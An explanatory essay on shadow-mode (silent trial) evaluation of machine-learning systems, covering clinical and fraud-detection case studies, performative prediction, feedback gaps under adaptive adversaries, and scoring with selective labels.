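# Shadow-mode evaluation of deployed systems under feedback and adaptive adversaries

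## What shadow mode is and what it can show

Shadow mode tests a new automated system on real, current cases before anyone relies on it. The new system receives the same inputs as the system already in charge, but its outputs only go into a log, so they affect nobody. Payment firms test fraud rules this way, and ride-hailing companies test retrained models. Hospitals usually call it a silent trial, and *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as other names.

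The *incumbent* is the system whose decisions take effect during the test. In a hospital, it is often a doctor following standard care. The *candidate* is the new model that might replace it. The candidate's *shadow score* is its performance on inputs that arrived while the incumbent was making the decisions. Whoever approves the launch would rather know the *deployed score*, which is the candidate's performance on inputs that arrive when its own decisions take effect. The *feedback gap* is the deployed score minus the shadow score, for the same model and measure. Nobody can calculate this gap from a shadow log, because the deployed score can't be measured until the candidate's decisions take effect.

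### A shadow run, step by step

A run starts by copying the live input. *Shadow tests*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a platform that passes requests to the production model and sends copies to the candidate in real time. The operator can choose to copy only some of the requests, such as a fifth, and the candidate then scores only those. Under the settings in AWS's *Create a shadow test*, the production model still answers every request, so the candidate doesn't decide any cases.

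The candidate then runs, and sometimes it fails. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment*, the manual for a program that applies rules to transactions, explains that the software suppresses every shadow-side error so that none affects the live response. If an event lacks a field the candidate needs, the software stores no shadow result for it. An evaluator who forgets to compare the number of logged results with the total volume will end up with a score for only the cases the candidate could process, which may well be the easy ones.

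Next, engineers block the candidate's side effects, which is the defining step of shadow mode. If the model only returns a number, they send the caller the incumbent's answer and withhold the candidate's. If the candidate also emails customers, freezes accounts or writes to a database that other programs read, they have to disconnect each of those channels too. In a hospital, the main risk is that a doctor sees the prediction.

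The log records both outputs, the time and a case identifier. The candidate's version also matters, because the counts should not mix results from two versions. ezrules prevents this by clearing a rule's shadow results whenever someone deploys a new version of the rule.

The evaluator then waits for outcomes. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had a model predict, on admission, how long each child would stay. Over six months and 1,052 admissions, they stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and compared them with the actual stays. Hospital stays end soon enough for this comparison, but lung cancer can take much longer to come to light. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer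 detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system in shadow mode on 13,802 chest X-rays from seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The run lasted two months, which was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so they assumed that 1% did and took the system's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) from a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed cancers. The assumed rate had little effect on the estimate of specificity (the share of healthy cases a system does not flag), which stayed between 78.7% and 79.9% at assumed rates between 0.5% and 2%. The sensitivity figure covers only cancers where human readers had already noticed something, because the team left out those for which the original radiology report described no abnormality.

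The last step is to compare the two systems' outputs. Both have handled the same cases, which removes a lot of noise. In a sample output from ezrules, the live rule held 391 of 4,820 transactions and the shadow rule would have held 612, or 57% more. An operations manager can use that figure to plan staffing, but it doesn't show whether the extra 221 holds would have been correct. The manual warns that shadow results come without labels for the right answer.

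### How it differs from other tests

The easiest alternative to run is a backtest, which tests the candidate on stored cases whose outcomes are often already known. A backtest can cover years of history in an afternoon. But the stored data may have been cleaned in ways that live data never is, and the mix of cases may have changed since. ezrules recommends a backtest first, to see whether a change is reasonable, and then a shadow run to see whether the result holds on today's traffic.

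A *canary release* lets the candidate decide a small part of the live cases. The fraction it decides is its *traffic share*. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* distinguishes gradual rollout, which splits traffic between models, from shadowing, which duplicates it. Uber's later *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025) describes a process in which each model goes through a backtest and, for online models, a shadow run before it receives a small share of traffic. The platform automatically restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor load cross a limit. These checks detect technical failures, but they would not detect a candidate that ran without technical faults and led fraudsters to change their methods.

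In a *randomised A/B test*, chance determines whether the incumbent or the candidate handles each person or case, and the evaluator compares the two groups' outcomes. A canary release exists to limit damage, and its slice of traffic need not be random. An A/B test exists to measure an effect, and it does so cleanly as long as there is no *interference*, meaning an effect of one group's treatment on the other group's outcomes. (A thief who gets refused in one group and tries again in the other is interference.)

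Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested one system on stored data, in a silent run and in a randomised experiment. Their software reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 stored notes, it reached an F1 score of 0.92 for current events. F1 combines the share of true events found with the share of alarms that were right. In a three-month silent run on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. Gallifant and colleagues report that performance fell and attribute this to changes in documentation and case mix, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the stored-note and silent-run results pool different labels. In the randomised experiment, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the software, and the median time per note was 428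 seconds without it and 242 with it. A silent run could not have measured this difference, because nobody uses the output during one. The experiment was not a live deployment either, since the staff worked through 20 notes that the researchers had picked.

### What a shadow run tests well

The best-documented case comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. In many infants it goes away without treatment, but others have an obstruction and need surgery. Telling the two groups apart can take years of repeated ultrasounds and some unpleasant invasive tests. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need an operation.

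They measured the model mainly by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The training data held 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients, and on a random fifth of them the model reached an AUC of 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

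From August to December 2020 the team ran the model silently. Clinicians treated their patients as usual, while a separate research group ran the model on images from the same visits and did not share the predictions. On 523 new observations from 150 patients, the AUC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

The team considered three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks against 61. The balance between left and right kidneys among the obstructed cases had shifted. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalisation. The team tested age and side first by giving the model both as extra inputs, and the AUC rose to 0.51. Setting all ages to zero brought it to 0.57, and doing the same with side brought it to 0.54, so neither explained much.

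The file format caused the problem. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and the usual preparation did not remove the difference. When the team added a step that saved each prepared image as a JPEG and read it back in, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial, with 711 observations from 202 patients. The AUC in that trial was 0.91, or 0.92 for a version that used only the images.

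The recovered AUC of 0.91 is more reliable than the 0.85, because the researchers arrived at 0.85 by trying out repairs on the same data that produced it, whereas the second trial used fresh patients. Even so, the recovery was less complete than the AUC suggests. At the threshold the team had set, the retrained model with age and side caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of unobstructed ones, a specificity of 54% compared with 69% in the original test. The AUC does not reflect this because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases, not on the threshold.

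Still, this is the kind of problem shadow mode is good at finding. A clerical detail caused most of the failure, though the patients' younger age was a clinically plausible explanation. The test on stored data missed the problem because its images came from the same JPEG collection as the training images. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, doctors would have received an alarm for every infant.

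A shadow run can also show when a change in the inputs does no harm. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, tested a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a relevant mutation. A hidden alert in the hospital's record system triggered a prediction when someone ordered the test. The live inputs differed in distribution from the stored ones despite careful matching. During the study, an update of the record system changed the names of medications, and the laboratory added genes to the test. The live AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 on stored data. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so the result does not rule out a real loss of several points.

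The Stanford run also shows how disagreements between model and physician can help explain errors. Their probability estimates fell on the same side of 50% in over 70% of cases. A haematologist then reviewed a sample of cases in which the two estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. Some disagreements came down to the physician's judgment. In others, the model lacked records from outside the hospital or free-text notes that contained earlier mutation results, a data feed problem that engineers can fix. Kim and colleagues also showed the model's estimates for the disputed cases to a separate group of haematologists, who changed their own estimates in 20% of the cases but never by enough to cross 50%. A candidate system that only advises people can therefore score well in shadow mode and still change almost no decisions.

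Shadow mode can also be used to check a model's *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated, which matters when an action depends on a particular probability. Checking calibration requires outcomes that the candidate has not influenced. Any outcomes observed in a shadow run meet this requirement, but they are not always available.

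Some checks, such as latency (the time a model takes to answer) and the number of alerts, don't require outcomes. A fraud filter that takes ten seconds at the checkout is useless however accurate it is, and engineers learn more about its speed from real traffic than from a quiet test machine. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) lists the number of alerts, along with the availability and timing of data, as suitable things to check in a silent phase. The number of alerts was nearly the whole purpose in Manchester, where Bramley and colleagues had to choose which of the software's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue. A list of 18 findings would have prioritised 10.8% of referrals and caught 90.8% of the cancers in the confirmed set. A list of 41 would have caught 97.3% of the cancers but prioritised 37.9% of referrals. The clinicians chose a list of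 32, which would have prioritised 21.6% of referrals and caught 95.9% of the cancers.

### Current practice

Shadow testing is routine in industry, at least by large firms' own accounts. Uber reported in 2025 that over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning included shadow testing, and that it planned to reach 100% within the year. The figure measures how often teams run the test, not how well the results predicted what happened after launch.

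Medical researchers are further behind and more open about it. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage. Of 1,214 records, 18 studies met their criteria, and only some of those involved silent running. They also discuss a 2026 scoping review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that terminology and reporting vary widely and that no formal guidance exists. Two studies described as silent trials may therefore have used rather different methods, so a reader has to check who could see the outputs, how long the run lasted and where the outcomes came from. McCradden and colleagues consider silent trials under-used and introduce an international consortium that aims to write guidance for them. An editorial on a recent collection of clinical machine-learning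 papers, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (2026), notes that most of the papers did not reach shadow testing or prospective trials.

### What the candidate never touches

*Feedback* is the effect of a system's present decisions on its later inputs or outcomes. For example, when a navigation app sends drivers off a jammed main road and down a side street, the side street fills up, and the next traffic reading reflects the app's own advice. Suppose a new routing model runs in shadow for a month and recommends the side street every day. Drivers never hear the recommendation, so the street stays empty and the predicted journey of ten minutes looks right. On the first morning after launch, a thousand cars turn into the street and the journey takes longer than predicted. The launch has changed the model's *exposure*, which is how often its decisions reach people,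 items or situations, and which ones they reach. In shadow the exposure is zero. Engineers call this an *open-loop* test because the model's outputs do not determine the next input, as they do in a *closed-loop* test.

Feedback can alter outcomes as well as inputs. To evaluate the kidney model, Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. This was a fair measure during the silent trial because the surgeons did not know the predictions. After a launch, a high score might lead a hesitant surgeon to operate, and the operation would then count as evidence that the score was right. If a warning instead leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. A negative feedback gap therefore does not always mean that the model has become less accurate. El Arab and colleagues cite work in which such loops made successful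 models appear to get worse after deployment, and *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* describes the same apparent decline in models whose real performance is stable.

An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent whose next move depends on the system's earlier decisions. An example is a fare dodger who notices that inspectors always stand at a station's north entrance and starts using the south one. An *oblivious adversary* would take the same entrance every day out of habit, wherever the inspectors stood. Suppose the transport company tests a new plan on paper, with inspectors at the south entrance, while the old plan stays in force. The new plan would have caught dozens of people a day, but they all use the south entrance because the old plan puts inspectors at the north. A week after the company adopts the new plan, they are using the north entrance again.

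In both examples, shadow mode is safe because none of the candidate's decisions reaches a driver, a patient or a fare dodger. For the same reason, it cannot show how people would react to those decisions. Running it longer does not help, because even a year of logs would record only reactions to the incumbent.

Suppose a payment company handles 10,000 payments a day, of which 300 are fraudulent. Its incumbent filter catches 240 of the 300, or 80%. A candidate in shadow mode would catch 276, or 92%, so missed frauds would drop from 60 a day to 24. These figures assume that the company knows the truth about every payment, which a real company does not. When a real filter blocks a payment, the payment never goes through, so no customer complains about it or confirms that it was fine. Outcomes that exist only for cases in which the incumbent took a particular action are called *selective labels*,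 and they make even the shadow score hard to compute.

Even if the company's 92% figure is right, the data feeds work, the answers come back in time and the probabilities are well calibrated, some or all of the 12-point gain may disappear after launch. All 300 daily frauds came from people who were dealing with the incumbent, and some of them had presumably learned what it lets through. Once the candidate is in force, they will start to learn what the candidate lets through. If attempts stay at 300 a day and the thieves behind 36 of the 276 payments it would catch find a way round it, the company will catch 240, the same number as before.

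## Stating what the shadow score is supposed to predict

At the invented payment company, the new filter's 92% catch rate was measured on thieves who were dealing with the old filter. A manager who treats it as a forecast for next quarter has swapped a hard question for an easier one. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this *target substitution*, and notes that even a plain instruction like "predict Y from X" leaves open the population, the time horizon and the intervention regime (whose actions are shaping the outcomes). The evaluator can avoid this substitution by writing down, before the run starts, what the score is meant to predict.

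### What the claim has to contain

A study's *estimand* is the quantity it sets out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining it before collecting data, by naming the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and any conditioning variables. A shadow run needs a similar list: the measure, the population, the time horizon, the traffic share and whose decisions are in force. For the invented filter, a complete claim might read: "If the candidate decides every card payment from 1 March, it will stop at least 88% of attempted frauds, counted by number, over the following three months."

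A candidate's live performance can depend on how it is measured, when it is measured, and what share of payments it decides. A filter that stops 92% of frauds by number may stop a far smaller share by value if it misses the large ones. Thieves may not notice the switch in the first week, but they probably will by the third month. If the candidate decides only 2% of payments, they may never find it worth studying.

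Researchers are often vague about what a test is supposed to show. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, checked 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to test a clinical prediction model on patients from another place or time. Only 50 stated specifically what the test was for, 23 were vague about it, and 17 just discussed doing such a test. Alpers and Westphal's framework treats a treatment decision made after the prediction as an "interfering event", because doctors may base that decision on the model once the hospital adopts it. The framework does not cover studies of patients' health after adoption.

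A model's shadow score depends on whose decisions are in force while it is measured. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that, in September 2022, listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within 12 months. The existing system continued to decide who received rental assistance. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and the list would have brought help to 17 people whom the existing system missed. But 12 of the 100 did receive rental assistance, which may have affected the 22% figure. If the agency had helped all 100 and the help had worked, fewer than 22 would have needed services, so the model's measured precision would have dropped even though people were better off. The researchers planned a separate randomised trial to test whether the assistance works.

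*Prediction meets causal inference* distinguishes four things a risk prediction can mean when treatment may intervene. For someone on this list, it could be:

- the chance of becoming homeless given whatever help turns up ("ignore treatment")
- the chance of either becoming homeless or getting help ("composite")
- the chance of becoming homeless before any help arrives ("while untreated")
- the chance of becoming homeless if no help came at all ("hypothetical").

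A shadow run measures the "ignore treatment" version, with the incumbent deciding who gets help. An agency choosing whom to help probably wants the "hypothetical" version, which is harder to check because some people in the data did get help. *From algorithms to action* describes the same problem in cancer care, where a validated prediction model stays dependable as long as treatment policy doesn't change, even though the model's purpose is to change it.

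Engineers can also use the written claim to decide what to log. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. In a shadow run, this means recording both the incumbent's action and the action the candidate would have taken on every case, because the difference between them matters.

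### The feedback gap in symbols

The standard notation comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In this notation, θ is a model and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when θ makes the decisions. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution D that does not depend on the model.

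Let φ be the incumbent and θ the candidate, and let S(θ, D) be θ's score on cases from D, with higher scores better. Then:

- shadow score = S(θ, D(φ))
- deployed score = S(θ, D(θ))
- feedback gap = S(θ, D(θ)) − S(θ, D(φ))

A company deciding whether to launch also wants to compare the deployed score with what it has now, which is S(φ, D(φ)). A little rearranging gives:

gain from launch = [S(θ, D(φ)) − S(φ, D(φ))] + feedback gap

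If outcomes are available, the evaluator can calculate everything in the square brackets from the shadow log. For the invented filter, the bracketed quantity is 12 points. She doesn't know the feedback gap, but it would have to be worse than −12 points to overturn the launch, which means thieves would have to get round more than about 13% of the candidate's blocks. Debating whether they will exceed that rate is more useful than debating whether feedback might be an issue.

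In a later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split the deployed loss in the same way to distinguish two ways to get a good result. These are *learning*, which means doing well on the current data, and *steering*, which means pushing the data towards a distribution on which the model does well. For example, a video platform can predict tastes better by studying them, or by showing people the same thing until their tastes become predictable. A positive feedback gap can come from either helpful or unpleasant steering, so it isn't necessarily good.

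The notation D(θ) leaves out the time period and the traffic share, both of which are in the written claim. It omits time because the basic theory assumes that launching the same model always produces the same distribution. An evaluator who cares about a 5% rollout over one month needs the distribution for that share and that month. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework does not consider the case with no model deployed, so it does not define the effect of introducing one. Letting φ stand for whatever makes the decisions now, including a doctor or a caseworker, solves this problem.

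### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues measure performance by loss, so lower is better. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying it. Its *decoupled risk* is its average loss on the distribution that results from deploying some other model, which is the shadow score expressed as a loss.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. There are two groups of people, X = +1 and X = −1. The outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Here θ measures how sharply the model separates the groups, μ measures the difference between them that exists regardless of the prediction, and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects outcomes. They have in mind cases like a bank that charges a riskier-looking group higher interest and thereby makes default more likely.

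When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and the incumbent is θ = 0, which predicts ½ for everyone, the squared losses are as follows.

| Candidate θ | Loss in the shadow run | Loss after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.33 | 0.2278 | 0.1833 |

The shadow run puts the three candidates in exactly the wrong order. It favours 0.20 because that is the true difference between the groups while the incumbent is in force. After launch, a sharper model makes the groups differ more, which makes outcomes easier to predict. (For the bank's customers in the riskier group, this is not an improvement.)

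Suppose the company launches 0.20, collects new data and retrains. The best fit is now 0.24, and repeating the process gives 0.248 and then values closer and closer to 0.25. At 0.25, retraining returns the same model, so Perdomo and colleagues call it *performatively stable*. The general formula for the stable model is μ/(1 − ε). Retraining never reaches the *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss after its own launch and is given by μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 here.

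A shadow run won't lead the company to the better model either. While 0.25 is deployed, a shadow run of 0.33 gives a loss of 0.1944 against the incumbent's 0.1875, so the company rejects a model whose loss would have been 0.1833 once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never give a reason to change the model.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if the loss function curves strongly enough and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when those conditions don't hold. Sometimes no stable model exists. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below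 ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining flips between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app has roughly this problem if drivers jam a side street when the app predicts it will be empty and avoid it when the app predicts a jam.

### Why more shadow data does not help

One might hope that a long enough run would reveal the feedback. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that in general it doesn't, using a model simple enough to check by hand. The setting is a financial market, where forecasts turn into trades and trades move prices. The next outcome is:

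Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

Here H is the history so far, μ(H) is what would happen on average if nobody acted, A is the action that the forecast triggers, and ε is now random noise. The *feedback coefficient* β is how far one unit of action moves the outcome. While the forecaster only watches, A is zero, so βA is zero and the records look identical whatever β is.

After launch, A is no longer zero, and Schmitt shows by expanding the squared error that the loss is quadratic in β. If μ(H) is H, H has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the forecaster predicts H and trades that amount, its loss after launch is β² + 0.25. This equals the passive loss of 0.25 when β = 0, but rises to 0.50 when β = 0.5 and 1.25 when β = −1. Passive data fit all three values equally well, however much data there is.

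A shadow run differs from this set-up only in that the incumbent is acting the whole time, and the difficulty remains. If the incumbent's action is a fixed function of the history, a(H), the records determine only the sum μ(H) + βa(H), and many pairs of μ and β give the same sum. When a candidate with action b(H) takes over, the outcome moves by β(b(H) − a(H)). So feedback in this model comes only from cases where the two systems would act differently. The evaluator can see from the log how often and by how much they differ, but doesn't know β. This holds only for a single step, because a thief who gets through once may come back with ten more payments on which the two systems would have agreed.

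Live records sometimes contain usable variation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers can recover the effect of predictions from recorded data if the system that collected the data was suitably randomised, had discrete outputs, or was complicated enough compared with the process it was predicting. Those guarantees don't hold if its predictions were continuous and deterministic. Every case also requires a record of the predictions.

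### A ranking that reverses

An evaluator might accept that the deployed score is unknown and still trust the shadow run to pick the better of two models. Schmitt's second result removes that comfort. The outcome without any action is H plus noise. A forecaster with setting c predicts cH, so c = 1 is the best possible passive forecaster and c′ = 0.25 is a timid one that predicts a quarter of the true signal. After launch, trading on the forecast pushes the outcome the other way, by γαcH, where γ is the strength of the push and α is the share of the market acting on the forecast. The loss becomes:

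(c(1 + γα) − 1)² + σ²

The timid forecaster wins as soon as γα exceeds (1 − c′)/(1 + c′). With c′ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.6. Schmitt sets γ at 1.35, so the order reverses at an adoption share of 0.6/1.35, or about 0.44. With the noise σ at 0.5, the losses are:

| Adoption α | Best passive forecaster (c = 1) | Timid forecaster (c′ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
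| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The timid forecaster improves as adoption rises, because the market's reaction pulls the outcome down towards its low predictions. A live trial at α = 0.2 would include real feedback but would still lead a firm to choose the wrong model for a full launch. Because α covers everyone who trades on a similar signal, it can also rise when a firm's competitors buy the same software.

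None of this shows that feedback is large anywhere in practice. The models are stylised, and Schmitt picked γ to make the crossing visible and describes the example as an illustration that uses no market data. Schmitt does cite studies in which published stock-market signals lost predictive power once they became widely known, and the losses of August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed at the same moment. Those episodes fit the mechanism, but they don't measure γ, and a published signal can also fade because it was partly a fluke. The theorems establish the narrower point that nobody can rule out a reversal from passive scores alone.

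### When the shadow score is good enough

Feedback that exists may still be too small to matter, and Schmitt gives a condition for this. Let L be the most that the loss can change when the outcome moves by one unit, and let κ(H) be the most that one unit of action can shift the distribution of the next outcome. (The shift is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) Then the one-step feedback gap, in either direction, is at most:

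L × the average of κ(H) × the size of the action

Suppose a trader measures loss as absolute error, so L is 1. Each million pounds of orders moves the next price by at most 0.01%, and the candidate's average order is two million pounds. The gap is then at most 0.02 percentage points. If the candidate beats a rival with the same order size by 0.10 points in passive data, feedback can reduce that lead by at most 0.04 points, so the ranking stands. With orders of twenty million, the bound on each gap rises to 0.20 points, and the passive data can't settle the ranking. The formula doesn't include the model's complexity, so a two-line rule that trades a pension fund's money may be less safe to judge from passive data than a huge neural network that places tiny orders.

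Schmitt's bound requires a value for κ from outside the shadow log, such as from physics, an earlier experiment or a well-studied market. It also holds the history fixed, so it covers changes in how a case turns out but not changes in which cases arrive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a broader bound that also allows for changes in inputs. In their bound, the deployed loss is at most the shadow loss plus a term that grows with the sensitivity of the data and the distance between the two models' parameters. This bound can't be used to compare a neural network with a doctor, because the distance between their parameters is undefined.

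*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that if the form of the response to deployment is given, an evaluator can compute the expected loss after launch from data collected before it. The result is only as accurate as the assumed response, and nobody knows what the response to a new fraud filter will be.

### What randomised actions add

Non-identifiability arises because the action never varies independently of the history, so the fix is to vary it on purpose. If chance decides whether A is 0 or 1, the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups is an estimate of β. Schmitt proves a general version with many features. With probability at least 1 − δ, ordinary regression on n randomised observations predicts the average outcome under a new policy to within:

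εₙ = (σL²/λ) √(2p log(2p/δ)/n)

In this formula, p is the number of coefficients and L is now a cap on the combined size of the features and the action. The estimate of the deployed loss is off by at most 2Bεₙ + εₙ², where B caps the forecast's distance from the true average outcome. Quadrupling the data halves εₙ. The term λ measures how much independent variation the data contain. If the actions barely vary, or always vary along with some feature, λ is close to zero and the guarantee is useless.

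The result also assumes that the response is linear. Real price impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the order's size. An experimenter who finds that a one-unit order moves the price by one tick, and assumes linearity, would predict 100 ticks for a 100-unit order, when the true figure is about 10. Small, safe experiments require this kind of extrapolation to larger orders.

The candidate can stay in shadow mode during such an experiment, because the incumbent's actions can supply the randomness. However, the experiment measures only the effect of single actions on their own outcomes. It doesn't show how people behave after weeks under a new rule, which is why randomised live designs come later.

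### Four questions before the run

The theory reduces to four questions that an evaluator can put to any system before spending money on a shadow run.

1. *Can the candidate's decisions change which cases arrive?* This means tracing the path from an output to the next input. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and describe several such paths. Decisions can change who ends up in the data, or alter the recorded characteristics of the people already there.

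2. *Can they change how the cases turn out?* A loan's interest rate can cause a default, and a follow-up call can prevent a readmission to hospital. Where nobody knows, a test exists, and its cost is worth calculating in advance (see below).

3. *Does anyone gain by getting round them?* In the usual model of strategic behaviour, people change what the system measures for as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. A new e-mail address costs a thief nothing, while nobody can change their age. The people concerned needn't be villains, either. Fybish and Susnjak mention a patient who exaggerates symptoms so that the hospital will offer more follow-up care. A yes here also affects the choice of measure, since ordinary regret ignores the reactions a system provokes and policy regret counts them.

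4. *At what traffic share?* The answer should include other firms that run something similar. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the example of a German employment service that tests a model in selected job centres, perhaps only in Bavaria, and wants to know its error across the country. The model steers people into training courses. In a trial there may be places for everyone it flags, and after a national launch there may not be.

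The test for changed outcomes comes from Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*. They assign predictions by coin toss before anyone trains a model, then check whether the outcomes of the two groups differ. Their formula gives the number of cases needed per group. If an outcome occurs in 10% of cases under one prediction and 20% under the other, the test needs about 98. For 10% against 12% it needs about 1,880, and for 10% against 11% about 7,220. With these numbers, the test has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the cutoff for significance. A conventional 80% chance requires roughly twice as many cases. They call the effects that a given number of cases cannot detect *regions of indistinguishability*, so a null result from a small test does not show that predictions have no effect. The simple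 version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike, and would miss a harm to one group that cancels a benefit to another. In medicine, assigning predictions at random may not be an option.

If the answers to the first three questions are no at the planned share, a shadow score is close to a deployed score. If any answer is yes but the effect is demonstrably small, the evaluator can bound the gap between the two scores and compare it with the candidate's lead. If the effect is unknown or large, the shadow run is still a good technical check, but claims about what will happen after launch need other evidence. Fybish and Susnjak offer a grid that rates the strength of the feedback and its consequences as low, medium or high. They rate aftershock prediction low on both and credit scoring high on both. They admit that these placements are subjective, so the grid is probably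 best used as a starting point for discussion among colleagues.

Shadow evidence is nearly sufficient for evaluating a hurricane forecast. Fybish and Susnjak point out that such a forecast can matter enormously to society and still have negligible feedback, since it does not change the storm's path or intensity. Storms also don't adapt to evade the forecast, and they behave the same whether one agency uses the model or fifty do. A meteorologist can run a new model silently for a season, compare its predicted tracks with the real ones, and expect similar accuracy after launch, provided that the season had enough storms. But if the claim is about deaths rather than tracks, the shadow score is no longer a guide, because a good forecast leads people to leave and the deaths don't happen.

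Shadow evidence alone cannot establish how well the invented fraud filter will work once deployed. The filter's decisions change which payments arrive, because a thief who gets blocked tries something else. They also change outcomes, because a blocked payment never goes through. Thieves gain directly by evading the filter, and the company plans to give it all the traffic. The shadow run supports the claim that the candidate would have caught 92% of the frauds among payments that arrived while the old filter was deciding. The claim that it will stop at least 88% over the three months from 1 March also depends on how thieves respond. At 300 attempts a day, the candidate would need to catch 264, so thieves could evade it on no more than 12 of its 276 daily catches, or about 4%. The shadow log provides no evidence about whether evasion will stay within that limit.

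## Scoring decisions whose outcomes were never observed

A real evaluator couldn't have calculated the invented payment company's catch rates of 80% and 92%, because she would have only selective labels, with no outcomes for blocked payments. She has to account for the missing outcomes before she can calculate a shadow score or consider what thieves will do after the launch.

The same thing happens wherever a decision also determines which outcomes people see. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that a lender learns whether somebody repays only if it grants the loan. A doctor who treats a patient doesn't see how the illness would have gone without treatment. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, which costs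 about 20 times as much, so the correct diagnosis is available only for patients who had both tests.

Doctors don't choose at random which patients get both tests. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. If 30% of the patients with both tests have the disease, 77% of those the model flags have it. If the hospital then runs the model on everyone with an electrocardiogram, and 5% of them have the disease, only 30% of those it flags have it.

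### Forty disputed payments

On an average day, the two filters in the invented example sort the company's 10,000 payments like this:

| Who blocks the payment | Payments | Frauds among them | Does the company learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 260 | 228 | No |
| Only the candidate | 80 | 48 | Yes |
| Only the incumbent | 40 | 12 | No |
| Neither | 9,620 | 12 | Yes |

Scoring both filters only on the payments with known outcomes is an easy mistake. Of these 9,700 payments, 60 were fraudulent, and the candidate would have caught 48 of them, or 80%, well below its true rate of 92%. Outcomes are known only for payments the incumbent let through, so the incumbent scores 0% on them and no filter could do worse.

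A fairer comparison starts from the payments on which the filters disagree. The 260 that both would block make no difference to the gain, whatever they were. The candidate's extra catch is therefore 48 minus the number of frauds among the 40 payments that only the incumbent blocks. Those 40 also determine how many good customers the change would annoy:

| Frauds among the 40 | Extra frauds stopped per day | Extra good payments blocked per day |
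|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | −8 |
| 12 (the truth) | 36 | 4 |
| 40 | 8 | 32 |

Someone who leaves the 40 out gets the top row without noticing the assumption behind it. Even the bottom row favours the candidate if the company counts only frauds. But stopping 8 more frauds while refusing 32 more customers is much worse than stopping 36 more while refusing 4, and a sensible manager might reject it.

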